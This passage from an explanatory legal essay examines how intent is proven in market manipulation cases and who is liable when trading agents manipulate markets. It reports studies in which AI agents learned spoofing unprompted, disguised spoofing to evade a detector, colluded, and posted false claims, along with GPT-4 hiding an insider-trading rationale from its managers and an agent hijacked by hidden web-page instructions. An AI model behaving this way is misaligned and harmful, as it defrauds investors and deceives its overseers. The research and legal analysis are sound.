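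The Court read each clause of section 17(a) separately. Clause (1) prohibits a "device, scheme, or artifice to defraud", which people employ knowingly. Clause (2) prohibits obtaining money by means of an untrue statement and contains no words about state of mind. Clause (3) covers a practice that "operates or would operate" as a fraud, so it depends on the effect on investors. The SEC argued that no clause required scienter, because Congress had removed the word "willfully" from a draft. The Court replied that Congress might equally have thought the word redundant in clause (1) and unwanted in the other two.

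If the fund manager misread a press release, section 10(b) does not cover her mistake, but the SEC could still sue her under section 17(a)(2) because she sold shares. Her state of mind would also affect the remedy, since a judge deciding whether to forbid future violations considers how deliberate the past ones were.

### Recklessness and willful blindness

Neither decision settled whether recklessness counts as scienter, and the Supreme Court still hasn't. Every federal appeals court to consider the question has accepted some form of recklessness. Many use the definition that Judge Cummings (1977), in *Sundstrand Corporation v. Sun Chemical Corporation*, borrowed from an Oklahoma trial court. That definition requires "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, and the danger must have been either known to the defendant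 or too obvious to miss.

The case shows that the second part of that definition can depend heavily on one conversation. Henry Meers was a director of Standard Kollsman Industries, and his firm stood to earn $150,000 if Standard Kollsman merged with Sundstrand. Another director, with support from an outside accounting firm, had questioned the company's accounts. The board discussed the criticism at at least 25 meetings, but Meers never mentioned it to Sundstrand. Cummings thought any reasonable person would have seen the danger, but he wrote that Meers would not be liable if he had genuinely forgotten the reports, however inexcusable that was.

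Meers could not plausibly say he had forgotten. On January 2, 1969, a week before Sundstrand signed an agreement to acquire Standard Kollsman shares, the critical director asked at a board meeting whether Sundstrand knew about the reports. The chairman said it did not. Meers was in the room, so the court concluded that he had consciously decided to keep quiet.

Willful blindness is harder to prove than recklessness, but courts treat it as knowledge. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. The case involved a Hong Kong company that copied SEB's patented deep fryer after buying one overseas, where it carried no US patent markings. The company then asked a lawyer whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that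 it was a copy.

By that standard, the fund manager would be willfully blind if she suspected that the hospital order was fake and told her assistant not to forward the company's reply. Simply failing to call the company would not be enough. The doctrine helps prosecutors when a statute requires knowledge, as the Commodity Exchange Act does for false market reports, because a defendant cannot avoid liability by arranging not to know.

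### What investors must show at the start

Investors who sue have to support their claims about the defendant's state of mind before they can see the defendant's messages. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires their complaint to state facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of the required state of mind. It also generally suspends the exchange of evidence while the judge considers whether to dismiss the suit. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s *"Strong Inference" Pleading Standard* (2007), Congress wanted a uniform standard, but the appeals courts disagreed about how demanding it was.

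The Supreme Court settled the dispute in *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007). Investors had accused Tellabs, a maker of fiber-optic network equipment, of overstating demand for its products. The Court held 8 to 1 that a judge must consider the allegations together, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2007) reported. The judge must also compare the inference of fraud with innocent explanations, and the suit survives if the inference of fraud is cogent and at least as compelling as any other.

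If fraud and an innocent explanation are equally likely, the investors can continue their suit, but they would lose at trial on the same evidence because they must then prove that fraud is more likely than not. Tellabs also argued that its chief executive had no financial motive to lie. The Court said that motive matters, but that investors can proceed without alleging one if their other allegations are strong enough. This pleading rule does not bind the SEC or prosecutors, who can also compel people to hand over documents before bringing a case.

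### A trader who admitted moving the price

Specific intent is much harder to prove than scienter. The CFTC found this when it sued Donald Wilson and his trading firm, DRW, in 2013 over the firm's bids for interest-rate futures at settlement time. DRW had worked out that the exchange was undervaluing those futures.

The exchange based its settlement price on the rates for ordinary swaps, but the futures had an extra benefit for buyers. When interest rates rose, buyers received cash every day and could invest it at the higher rates. When rates fell, they had to pay, but could borrow the money more cheaply. The futures lacked the adjustment that cancelled this benefit in ordinary swaps. DRW calculated this benefit before it built its position, so the CFTC could not easily dismiss the calculation as an excuse invented for trial.

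Goelman (2019), who led the CFTC's enforcement division when the case went to trial, pointed out in *Decision in DRW Makes It Even Harder For The CFTC To Prove Up Manipulation* that Wilson admitted trying to move the price. But a trader who believes a price is too low, and bids to bring it closer to the true value, does not intend to create an artificial price. Judge Sullivan ruled against the CFTC on every claim, writing that "it is not illegal to be smarter than your counterparties."

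*CFTC v. Wilson* (2018), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, concluded that profitable trades in a thin market would not prove manipulation without other evidence that the trader intended to cause artificial prices. Such evidence is hard to find because a thin market has few independent prices to test the trader's belief about the right price against. A message in which Wilson said the bids were too high would probably have helped the CFTC more than further analysis of the trading.

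The broader antifraud rule, Rule 180.1, took effect on August 15, 2011, just as the trading in the DRW case ended. Under it, the CFTC must prove some kind of fraud or deception, but not specific intent or an artificial price. In *CFTC v. Kraft Foods* (2015), the agency alleged that Kraft had bought about $90 million of wheat futures without meaning to take the wheat. According to the agency, sellers of physical wheat would think that Kraft no longer needed theirs and lower their prices. A Chicago judge agreed with Kraft that the rule requires fraud, but let the claim proceed because the purchases could have sent a false signal about Kraft's needs.

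Sullivan & Cromwell thought it was unclear how the DRW ruling would affect cases under the newer provision. DRW might well have won under that provision too, since it is hard to call a bid deceptive when the bidder wants to trade at that price. The newer provision helps the CFTC much more against people who lie or who place orders they do not want filled.

### The evidence and the usual answers

Few defendants admit what they intended, so most cases rest on circumstantial evidence.

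| Evidence | What it suggests | How defendants answer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A plan, or knowledge that a claim was false | It was a joke or a boast, or the rest of the conversation changes its meaning |
| Trading patterns | Some orders had a different purpose from others | Honest strategies leave similar patterns, and the expert chose the wrong comparison |
| Sales soon after posts | The person posted in order to sell | The price reached a target set long before |
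| Source code and instructions to programmers | Someone designed the conduct | The feature limited risk, or the defendant did not understand it |
| Test results | The person knew what a strategy did before using it | The defendant never read them, or real trading turned out differently |
| Ignored alerts | From that date, the person knew of the problem or the danger was obvious | The system produced too many false alarms, or someone reviewed the alert and cleared it |

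Timing evidence can look more conclusive than it is. Suppose a promoter sells shares in about one trading hour out of five, but sold within an hour of 18 of their last 20 posts. If posts and sales were unrelated, the chance of 18 or more such matches would be

$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{20-k}\approx 3.3\times10^{-11}$$

or about one in 30 billion. That rules out coincidence but not the innocent explanation in the table. If the posts raised the price and the promoter always sold after a 10 percent gain, the sales would follow the posts anyway. Investigators should therefore look at the posts that failed to move the price. A promoter who sold after those as well was not waiting for a target. Sell orders entered before the post, like Andrew Left's, are also hard to explain as a reaction to the price.

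Source code is most useful as evidence of intent alongside the request that led to it. Navinder Sarao, a London trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, had emailed a software company to ask for a function that would cancel an order if the market got close to it. Without that email, the code might have looked like a way to limit risk. Test results can also be used to rebut the claim that code was meant to limit risk. If a trader's own tests show that a strategy makes $4,000 a day with large bids that never fill and loses money without them, the trader can hardly say that the bids were incidental. The investigator still has to show that the trader saw the results.

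Alerts and warnings are useful evidence of when a person knew about misconduct. In *Aaron*, the trial judge inferred scienter from the supervisor's failure to act after the lawyer's two calls. A warning is weak evidence of what someone knew before receiving it. Compliance staff who receive hundreds of automated alerts a day may close an important one in good faith, but closing 20 alerts about the same trader's cancelled orders is harder to excuse.

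### Prompts and chat logs

People now also leave evidence of their thinking when they ask AI systems for help. If the fund manager had asked a chatbot how to make a hospital order sound credible, her prompt would be strong evidence that she knew the order was false. Asking how long small stocks usually rise after good news would be more ambiguous, because honest investors ask that too. She could say that she was curious, the question was hypothetical, or someone else was using her account.

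A trader's prompt to a chatbot is her own statement, but the chatbot's reply is not. The reply shows at most what information she received, and only if she read it. Suppose she described a trading plan and the chatbot warned that it looked like spoofing. If she went ahead, the warning would support a finding that she knew of the danger, but the log would help her if she dropped the plan. If the chatbot wrongly told her that the plan was lawful, she could offer the reply as evidence of good faith, although it would not be advice from a lawyer.

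Prosecutors can often obtain these logs, even when the user was preparing a legal defense. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that a defendant could not withhold his conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from the government. The decision concerns only attorney-client privilege and the protection of lawyers' preparatory work, although lawyers have sometimes presented it as a market manipulation decision. The indictment accuses Bradley Heppner of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million through false representations and undisclosed deals that benefited him, not of placing manipulative orders or running a pump-and-dump.

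After Heppner learned that he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Rakoff gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege did not cover them:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it collect them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
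- Heppner was not using Claude to obtain legal advice, since his lawyers had not told him to use it and Claude disclaims giving such advice.

Rakoff called the third point a closer question. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed the work, Claude might arguably have functioned like an expert hired by a lawyer, and privilege can cover communications with such experts. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. The separate protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply either, because Heppner had created the documents on his own and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

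According to the law firm Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026), commentators overstated Judge Rakoff's decision in *Heppner* by suggesting that any use of generative AI on a legal matter waives privilege. Another court had ruled on a similar question a week earlier in *Warner v. Gilbarco* (NDNY Federal Court Bar Association, *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*). AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes *Warner* as protecting legal preparation done with AI, so other judges may not follow Rakoff.

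The disagreement between the two decisions matters little for most evidence of manipulation. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a post or when to sell is not preparing for litigation, so they would have no serious claim to privilege under either decision.

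## What trading agents have learned to do without instruction

An operator who tells an agent only to make money may leave no messages or prompts about deceiving other traders. The case may then depend on whether the operator could have expected the agent to manipulate the market without being told to. Most of the evidence on this question comes from simulated markets, where researchers give software a goal and record the strategy it learns.

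### Choosing the tone of a post

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes the experiment closest to an automated pump-and-dump. About every 30 seconds, a trading agent chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number between −1 and 1 that set the tone of a social media post. The code turned the number into words such as "extremely negative" and prompted Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, to write the post as an opinionated stock analyst who felt that way about the stock's recent orders.

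A second trader, the reader, acted about once a minute. It used another program to label the posts in its feed as positive, neutral or negative, and traded on the assumption that the price would follow the prevailing mood.

The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and nothing told it what the tone number did. It learned by a method called TD3, in which one neural network chooses actions while two others, the critics, estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Training moves the critics' estimates toward a target:

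$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s', a')$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *γ* is the discount factor, and *Q* is a critic's estimate of the value of the next action *a′* in the next market state *s′*. Using the lower of the two estimates keeps the agent from favoring strategies whose value one critic overestimates.

Byrd replayed complete Nasdaq order data for nine symbols through a simulated exchange, using one hour from each of five days. The agent and the reader traded in the same market in 360 trials, and the agent also posted in half of them. Its average profit was about $533 without posting and $803 with posting, an increase of 51 percent. The table also includes earlier trials in which the agent traded without the reader.

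| Symbol | Agent alone | With reader, no posts | With reader and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $385 | $570 | $893 |
| AMD | $837 | $437 | $1,200 |
| Amazon | $763 | $773 | $1,086 |
| Alphabet | $506 | $742 | $299 |
| Intel | $18 | $95 | $117 |
| Nvidia | $1,040 | $751 | $1,273 |
| Palantir | $137 | $33 | −$15 |
| S&P 500 fund | $814 | $568 | $1,032 |
| Tesla | $164 | $826 | $1,344 |
| Average | $518 | $533 | $803 |

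Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to influence the reader, but the increase could easily be chance. Each symbol had only about 20 trials per condition, and for most symbols the standard deviation of profit was between $1,300 and $2,700. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = \frac{1}{9}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\frac{s_{i,1}^2+s_{i,2}^2}{20}} \approx \$197$$

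where *s* is the standard deviation for each symbol without posts (1) and with them (2). The $270 increase is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the conventional 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. Both conditions used the same five days, so a day-by-day comparison might be more precise, but the published tables don't allow one. The Tesla row shows how noisy the figures are. Profit there rose by $662 when the reader joined the market, before the agent could post anything.

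Another reason for doubt is that the agent's posts increased the reader's average loss by only $2.45, from $17.30 to $19.75, while the agent gained $270. The agent may have profited indirectly, by getting the reader to push the price and then trading against the replayed orders. But Byrd did not report whether the posts' tone matched the agent's position, for instance whether posts turned positive just before it sold. Trials with a random tone would also have helped test this explanation.

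The agent might not do as well on new data. Byrd used only the agent's training hours to test the effect of posting. When the agent traded alone in a later half hour of the same day, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. The reader never learned from its losses, whereas a real trader might stop trusting the feed. Byrd suggested replacing the reader with one that learns.

Even if the effect is real, the agent learned to choose a tone, not to lie. Some posts were false, including one that described 10,000 Apple shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes", but that was Llama's error, not the agent's choice. Another post announced "I'm shorting big time", which could be true only by chance because Llama's prompt did not include the agent's holdings. An operator who builds such a system should expect false posts whether or not the agent learns to profit from them. Byrd published a version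 of the work that November as *The Accidental Pump and Dump*.

### Losing on trades to move a benchmark

An agent can also manipulate a market without posting anything if it holds contracts whose value depends on a benchmark, such as an average price or an interest rate. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. The manipulator could hold at most ten units of the traded security, but had contracts on 40 units of the benchmark. Its total profit was

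$$V = V_{\text{trading}} + \psi\,\beta$$

where *β* is the benchmark and *ψ* is 40 or −40, depending on whether the manipulator gained from a higher or a lower benchmark. If it raised the benchmark by 100, its contracts would gain 4,000, so it would still come out ahead after losing 3,000 on the trades.

In this version the researchers wrote the tactic themselves. The manipulator shifted the price of every order in the direction that helped its contracts. It could choose among five sizes of shift, from zero to 5,000, for a security worth about 100,000 on average. The researchers then looked for equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching. They did this in three kinds of market, which differed in how volatile the security's value was and how accurately traders could observe it. In every equilibrium they found, the manipulator chose a shift of 2,500.

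The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more on its benchmark contracts. The ordinary traders gained too, because the manipulator gave them better prices. The losers were people outside the market who held the opposite side of benchmark contracts, so an investigator who looked for victims only among the traders would have missed the harm.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep reinforcement learning, and reported the same pattern of gains and losses. A firm that rewards an agent for the profit of its whole portfolio can make losing trades worthwhile if that portfolio includes a contract tied to the price the agent trades at. The firm is well placed to notice this in advance, and could instead reward the agent only for its trading profit.

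### Learning to spoof

The strongest evidence of uninstructed manipulation concerns spoofing. Researchers have studied spoofing as a reinforcement learning problem since at least *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015). *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) later tested whether an agent told only to make a profit would learn to spoof.

The simulated market had 1,000 traders who compared the price with their own valuations, and ten fast traders who forecast prices from the order book. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation and updates it after every result. It could buy immediately, place a bid just below the market, sell, cancel its orders, replace an old bid with a new one, or do nothing. A restricted version could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing.

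Byrd also trained a detector on orders from a handwritten spoofing program. The detector scored sequences of 20 actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a closer resemblance to spoofing.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Detector score | Average loss per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Handwritten spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
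| Restricted learning agent | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learning agent | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Unrestricted agent with a spoofing penalty | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |

The losses leave out the fastest order-book trader, which Byrd reported separately. The unrestricted agent's profit and the losses beside it are for bids of 2,500 shares, while its detector score is an average over all the sizes tested. With other sizes, its profit ranged from $23,644 to $120,997, always far above the restricted agent's. Byrd thought its occasional very large losses probably came from bids that traded by accident, a risk human spoofers also take.

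The ten order-book traders lost much more than the agent gained. At the most profitable size, 1,500 shares, they lost about $5 million a day in total. The agent kept a little over 2 percent of that, and nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, whom the order-book traders could no longer exploit. A penalty based on the agent's profit would therefore have been a small fraction of the victims' losses.

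The agent had only a few actions to choose from, though, and Byrd had already checked that handwritten spoofing rules would be profitable with them. The ten victims also never changed how they read the order book. Byrd identified spoofing by a high detector score, which does not establish the intent to cancel that the American ban requires. Still, the agent found a strategy that closely resembled spoofing, even though no reward referred to it.

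Byrd then tried to train the agent out of the behavior by multiplying the reward from each profitable sale by one minus the detector score. A sale that made $1,000 after a sequence scored at 0.8 would earn a reward of 200. This penalty reduced the average score to 0.072 and left about a third of the profit. A second method, which made the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions, produced a slightly lower score and slightly more profit.

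But the penalized agent still made about 50 times as much as the restricted one, and most of the order-book traders lost over $80,000 each. It may have found a lawful use for waiting bids, or a milder form of spoofing that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledged that the method can only inhibit behavior the detector recognizes. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which a program learned to disguise spoofing as market making. A detector trained against the program eventually forced it to switch to genuine market making.

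### Collusion and induced bubbles

Several agents can also learn to cooperate at other traders' expense. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $10.00 is worth $11.20, and every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by 10 cents. For simplicity, each pays the final price for all their shares. If both buy 4,000, the price reaches $10.80 and each makes $1,600. If both hold back and buy only 3,000, the price reaches $10.60 and each makes $1,800. But if one then cheats and buys 4,500, the cheater makes $2,025 and the other makes $1,350. People usually need to communicate to keep such an arrangement going.

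Trading algorithms may not need instruction to earn more than competitive profits, according to Itay Goldstein. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* summarizes experiments by Goldstein and Winston Dou, both Wharton economists, and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They replaced the informed traders in a simulated market with Q-learning algorithms. The other participants included a market maker and noise traders, whose orders carry no information about value. The algorithms earned more than competitive profits when there was little noise trading or a lot of it, but not in between.

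When prices had little noise, heavy trading by any one trader was visible in the price. The algorithms learned to hold back until the price crossed a threshold and then trade aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable to cheat by trading too heavily. When prices had a lot of noise, aggressive trades sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms gave up on them too readily. Goldstein and the other researchers call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

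This kind of collusion is closer to an antitrust problem than to manipulation, because holding back does not by itself give the market a false signal. The collusion still made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for explicit communication or intent before acting, and these algorithms had neither.

A second set of experiments produced something much closer to manipulation. These experiments used a more advanced form of Q-learning that anticipates how the market will develop and plans for it. In a March 2026 talk, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) described planning as the core technology behind agentic AI. When a share's true value rose, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above that value. Trend followers, who buy because a price is rising, joined in. The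 agents then sold together, and the price fell back to the true value. The simpler algorithms did not do this.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as coordinated manipulation of such investors. American courts might disagree, because this would be open-market manipulation and could happen without any person having a bad purpose.

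### Language models in assigned roles

When researchers build manipulation into an agent's goal, an operator can learn much less from the experiment about what to expect. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), for example, models manipulation and wash trading (trades that create a false appearance of activity) by rewarding agents for following momentum and for trading a lot. The agents learned on their own how to earn the reward, but the researchers had chosen the behavior it encouraged.

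The same problem affects *Your Agent Says Yes* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested language-model agents on a virtual exchange. Ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 traded crypto-assets and exchanged messages in eight runs of 72 rounds each. One agent, the "whale", had $500,000 and instructions to launch a token (the prompt suggested the name MOON), recruit a promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit.

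In one run, the whale launched MOON and asked the promoter to say it had "community momentum". The promoter bought some, publicly predicted a three- to fivefold gain with "limited downside", and privately planned to sell three rounds later. An agent playing a small investor bought MOON, citing the promoter's analysis. In the third round, the whale and the promoter both announced sales that had not happened. Software that screened individual trades blocked some of the whale's attempts to sell, but it did not screen messages. The whale's balance eventually fell to zero.

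The model chose the wording and timing of its false claims, so an operator who assigns a model a manipulative role can expect convincing false claims without dictating them. But the researchers note that they did not test whether a model would invent the tactic unprompted. A direct test would give the same model a trading account, a way to post and the goal of making money, then compare its behavior with trials in which no other trader could see the posts.

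Related experiments suggest that AI agents might act harmfully without being told to. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sara Fish and two co-authors in which language-model agents learned collusive pricing. In 2023, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, put GPT-4 in charge of simulated trading, pressured it to perform and gave it an insider tip. GPT-4 often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its managers. Nobody had told it to break the law, though this was insider trading rather than manipulation, and the model is now old.

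### What carries over to real markets

Goldstein considers the experimental results "quite credible" as evidence about real markets because AI agents, unlike human subjects, do not know whether they are in a laboratory. That is a good reason to expect the same algorithm to behave the same way in the same market, though it may not hold for language models, which read a description of their situation and could notice signs of a test. But a simulation can also misrepresent the market. Goldstein's results changed with the amount of noise, and both of Byrd's experiments included traders who kept following a signal that was losing them money.

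Real markets have some of the conditions that made manipulation profitable. Many trading programs react to the order book, and Michael Coscia exploited those reactions. In *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) used a simple model of the order book to work out when a learning algorithm would start to spoof, and found that conditions on Nasdaq were conducive to it. Other agents could likewise pick up an agent's posts through tools that track social media mood.

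But learning is harder in a real market. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put deep-learning traders in a market calibrated to produce realistic price patterns. The traders learned the right kinds of behavior but did not reach the best possible strategy. Manipulation may be especially hard to discover by live trial and error, because each failed attempt costs money and other traders adapt.

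Whether an agent can learn to spoof also depends on how the firm trains it. If the training only replays old orders, a false bid cannot attract new buyers, so the agent has no way to learn that spoofing works. If the simulator includes traders who react, as in Byrd's 2022 experiment, the agent can learn to spoof before it reaches a real exchange, and the firm can look for spoofing in the simulator first. Kurshan and colleagues write that spoofing by trading agents "arises often" in research, but the researchers usually built their markets to find out whether it could.

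No regulator or court appears to have documented a real case in which a trading agent learned to manipulate a market without instruction. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) reported no evidence of AI collusion in financial markets. The absence of cases is weak reassurance because, as Goldstein points out, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Deliberate manipulation may remain the more common problem. Michael Wellman, one of the researchers behind the benchmark experiments, said in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation* that people who already manipulate markets will probably adopt the latest tools.

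To tell the two kinds of case apart, an investigator would need evidence beyond exchange records, including the agent's reward, its training data or simulator, and the results its operator saw before letting it trade.

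## Whose intent counts when the agent chose the conduct

Even if complete training records show that an agent found a manipulative strategy by itself, liability under the American rules on fraud and spoofing would still require that a person intended the conduct or, under some rules, was reckless. The operator is the obvious person to examine, and the result depends heavily on what the operator said and saw.

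Suppose an agent controls a brokerage account, a futures account and a social media account. As in the earlier example, it buys shares in a medical device maker, posts about the invented hospital order and sells at a $60,000 profit. It also places large bids in both those shares and oil futures, then cancels them once its small sell order has filled. The shares trade in New York and Frankfurt, so the EU's rules apply too, and the American spoofing ban applies to the futures.

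The agent does the same things under four sets of facts:

- Instructed: the operator told it to invent good news, sell into the rise and use bids that it would pull before they traded.
- Tolerated: the operator asked only for profit, but read the agent's log after a week, saw the invented news and the cancelled bids, and left it running.
- Unprompted: the operator asked only for profit and had no warning.
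- Hijacked: an outsider who already owned the shares hid instructions in a web page, and the agent read and followed them.

No court appears to have decided a case in which software chose the conduct, so the results below are predictions.

| Facts | US criminal law | SEC civil enforcement | Spoofing ban | EU administrative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Operator guilty of fraud, because the instruction shows intent | Operator liable, because intent satisfies every provision | Violation, because the operator wanted the bids cancelled | Manipulation through both orders and posts |
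| Tolerated | Operator probably guilty for what followed the reading of the log | Operator liable from that day, for knowledge or at least recklessness | Probably a violation from that day, though knowing about cancellations is not quite intending them | Manipulation, and the operator knew the news was false |
| Unprompted | Not guilty, because nobody intended to defraud | No section 10(b) violation unless the operator was reckless; negligence under section 17(a)(2) or (3) is possible | No violation, because no person intended to cancel | The orders probably count without intent; the post counts if the operator ought to have known it was false |
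| Hijacked | Outsider guilty, operator not | Outsider liable; operator only if careless | Outsider, if the hidden instructions covered the bids | Outsider; the operator has some risk over the orders |

In the tolerated case, prosecutors could treat the operator as more than a bystander, because the operator kept the agent switched on, left money in its account and took the profit. Section 2(b) of Title 18 punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves, and that wording does not require the act to be done through another human being. The case would still depend heavily on the evidence. A message saying "leave it on, it's working" would be far stronger than proof that the operator once opened a log with 4,000 entries.

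The EU result in the unprompted case is also less certain than it appears from the regulation, because national law can require some fault before a regulator imposes a fine. German law, for example, requires intent or gross carelessness.

The hijacked operator may be innocent and still lose the $60,000. The SEC can sue a "relief defendant", someone who did nothing wrong but holds the proceeds of another person's fraud without a legitimate claim to them. The operator would answer that it has a legitimate claim because the agent risked the operator's own money. The SEC could not use this route if the agent invented the scheme unprompted, because there would be no fraudster whose proceeds it could trace. A careful operator whose agent did so might therefore keep money that the victim of a hijacking has to return.

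### The software as a tool

Criminal law has long held people responsible for what they do through an instrument, even when the instrument is an innocent person. An adult who sends a small child into a shop to steal is guilty of the theft. Software is a simpler case because there is no other person to blame. In Michael Coscia's spoofing case, his programs placed and cancelled every order, and the court considered only what he intended them to do.

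This route covers the instructed case and most of the tolerated one. It works badly in the unprompted case because the only intent behind a tool is its user's. Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), wrote that a program's design can reveal at most the goals its users or creators had and the means they allowed. Making money is a lawful goal, so any unlawful intent would have to be found in the means they allowed.

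Permission is usually weak evidence of intent. Giving an agent a social media account doesn't show that the operator wanted false posts, just as giving a salesman a telephone doesn't show that his employer wanted telephone fraud. But some settings are hard to explain innocently. If the operator let the agent post only about shares it was about to sell, or removed a filter that had been blocking unsupported claims, the configuration would be nearly as strong evidence of intent as an instruction to mislead.

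### Recklessness in design, testing and monitoring

Recklessness satisfies the intent requirement in most SEC cases under section 10(b), and in CFTC cases under Rule 180.1. This is the best argument that existing law covers agents that nobody told to manipulate.

A trading firm might train its agent in a simulator where other traders react to orders. Its test report might show that the agent's large bids traded 0.1 percent of the time and that the agent lost money without them. If the head of trading read the report and approved the agent anyway, they knew the danger of misleading other traders. A retail customer, by contrast, might type "grow my account" into an app and never connect it to anything that posts. Failing to study how the agent cancels its orders may be careless, but it is hardly an extreme departure from what ordinary customers do.

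Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, draws a similar distinction for AI cases generally, arguing that liability should depend on how responsibly each person behaved given what they knew of the system's tendencies. On that approach, the experiments in which agents learned to spoof count more against a professional firm than against the retail customer, because the firm's engineers could be expected to know about them.

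Operators will say they could not have predicted the particular scheme. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence law, argues that a novel or obscure chain of causes should not excuse the people behind an autonomous agent. That seems right for posts. Even an operator who cannot foresee that an agent will invent an order from a hospital chain can foresee that a language model with a social media account will sometimes publish false statements. The argument is less persuasive under section 10(b), where the danger must be so obvious that the operator was effectively aware of it, a much higher standard than negligence.

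Recklessness is not enough to violate the spoofing ban or the fraud statutes that prosecutors prefer, so even someone who runs an agent badly may face an SEC penalty but not be convicted.

The law firm Ropes & Gray advised financial institutions in April 2026 to document what users intend and to audit their algorithms' trading regularly. If an audit finds cancelled bids and the operator does not act on them, the operator moves from the unprompted case to the tolerated one. A cynical operator therefore has an incentive not to audit. The doctrine of willful blindness does not fully remove this incentive, because it applies only to someone who already believes wrongdoing is highly probable. A recklessness standard reduces the incentive more, at least for professionals who skip tests their competitors run.

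### What a company knows through its staff

Most large operators are companies, and a company has no mind of its own. Courts therefore usually look to an employee's intent under respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. In fraud cases, they attribute both the employee's act and intent to the company. The Supreme Court accepted this for a crime requiring intent in a 1909 case against a railroad.

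The rule is hard to apply when one employee makes a statement and another knows it is false. The Supreme Court has never decided how to establish a company's scienter in such cases. Erickson (2024), in a *Columbia Law Review* note, describes a long-standing split among the federal appeals courts.

| Approach | Whose state of mind counts | Appeals courts |
|---|---|---|
| Respondeat superior | An individual who made or approved the statement, or supplied material for it | Fifth, Eleventh |
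| Unnamed culprit | At least one employee with scienter, whom investors need not identify in their complaint | Fourth, Seventh |
| Senior managers | Those who made or contributed to the statement, and senior managers who tolerated it | Sixth |
| Collective scienter | Potentially, several people's knowledge or conduct combined | Second, Ninth |
| Undecided | Open | First, Third, Eighth, Tenth |

The circuits do not all fit neatly into the table's categories. Erickson notes that the Fifth Circuit makes exceptions in special circumstances, and that the Second and Ninth Circuits rarely apply collective scienter. According to Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter*, the statements supporting the doctrine by the Second, Seventh and Ninth Circuits did not decide their cases, so they do not bind later judges.

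In the best-known example, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that if General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in a year and the true number was zero, someone senior enough to know it was false must have approved the announcement, even if investors could not name that person. The inference relies on companies' normal practice of having people approve such announcements before publication. It fails if an agent wrote and posted the announcement in four seconds, because there may have been no approval.

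Suppose a trading firm owns the agent. An engineer knows from the simulator that the agent's large bids never trade, a communications assistant has twice deleted invented news from the agent's account, and a compliance officer knows that the agent sells soon after it posts. None of them knows what the others know. A court that accepts collective scienter might combine what the three employees know and conclude that the firm knew its agent was deceiving people for profit, but a court that requires one culpable individual would probably dismiss the claim.

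Even the Second Circuit might do so. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), it held that corporate scienter requires some connection between the employees who knew of a problem and the company's misleading statements, according to Proskauer's *Corporate scienter requires link between employees with knowledge and the alleged misstatements*. The firm's engineer had no connection to the posts.

The Sixth Circuit's approach suits the tolerated case better because it considers the state of mind of a senior manager who tolerates a false statement after publication. If a senior manager reads the post about the invented hospital order and leaves it online, that could establish the firm's scienter even if the manager did not help write it.

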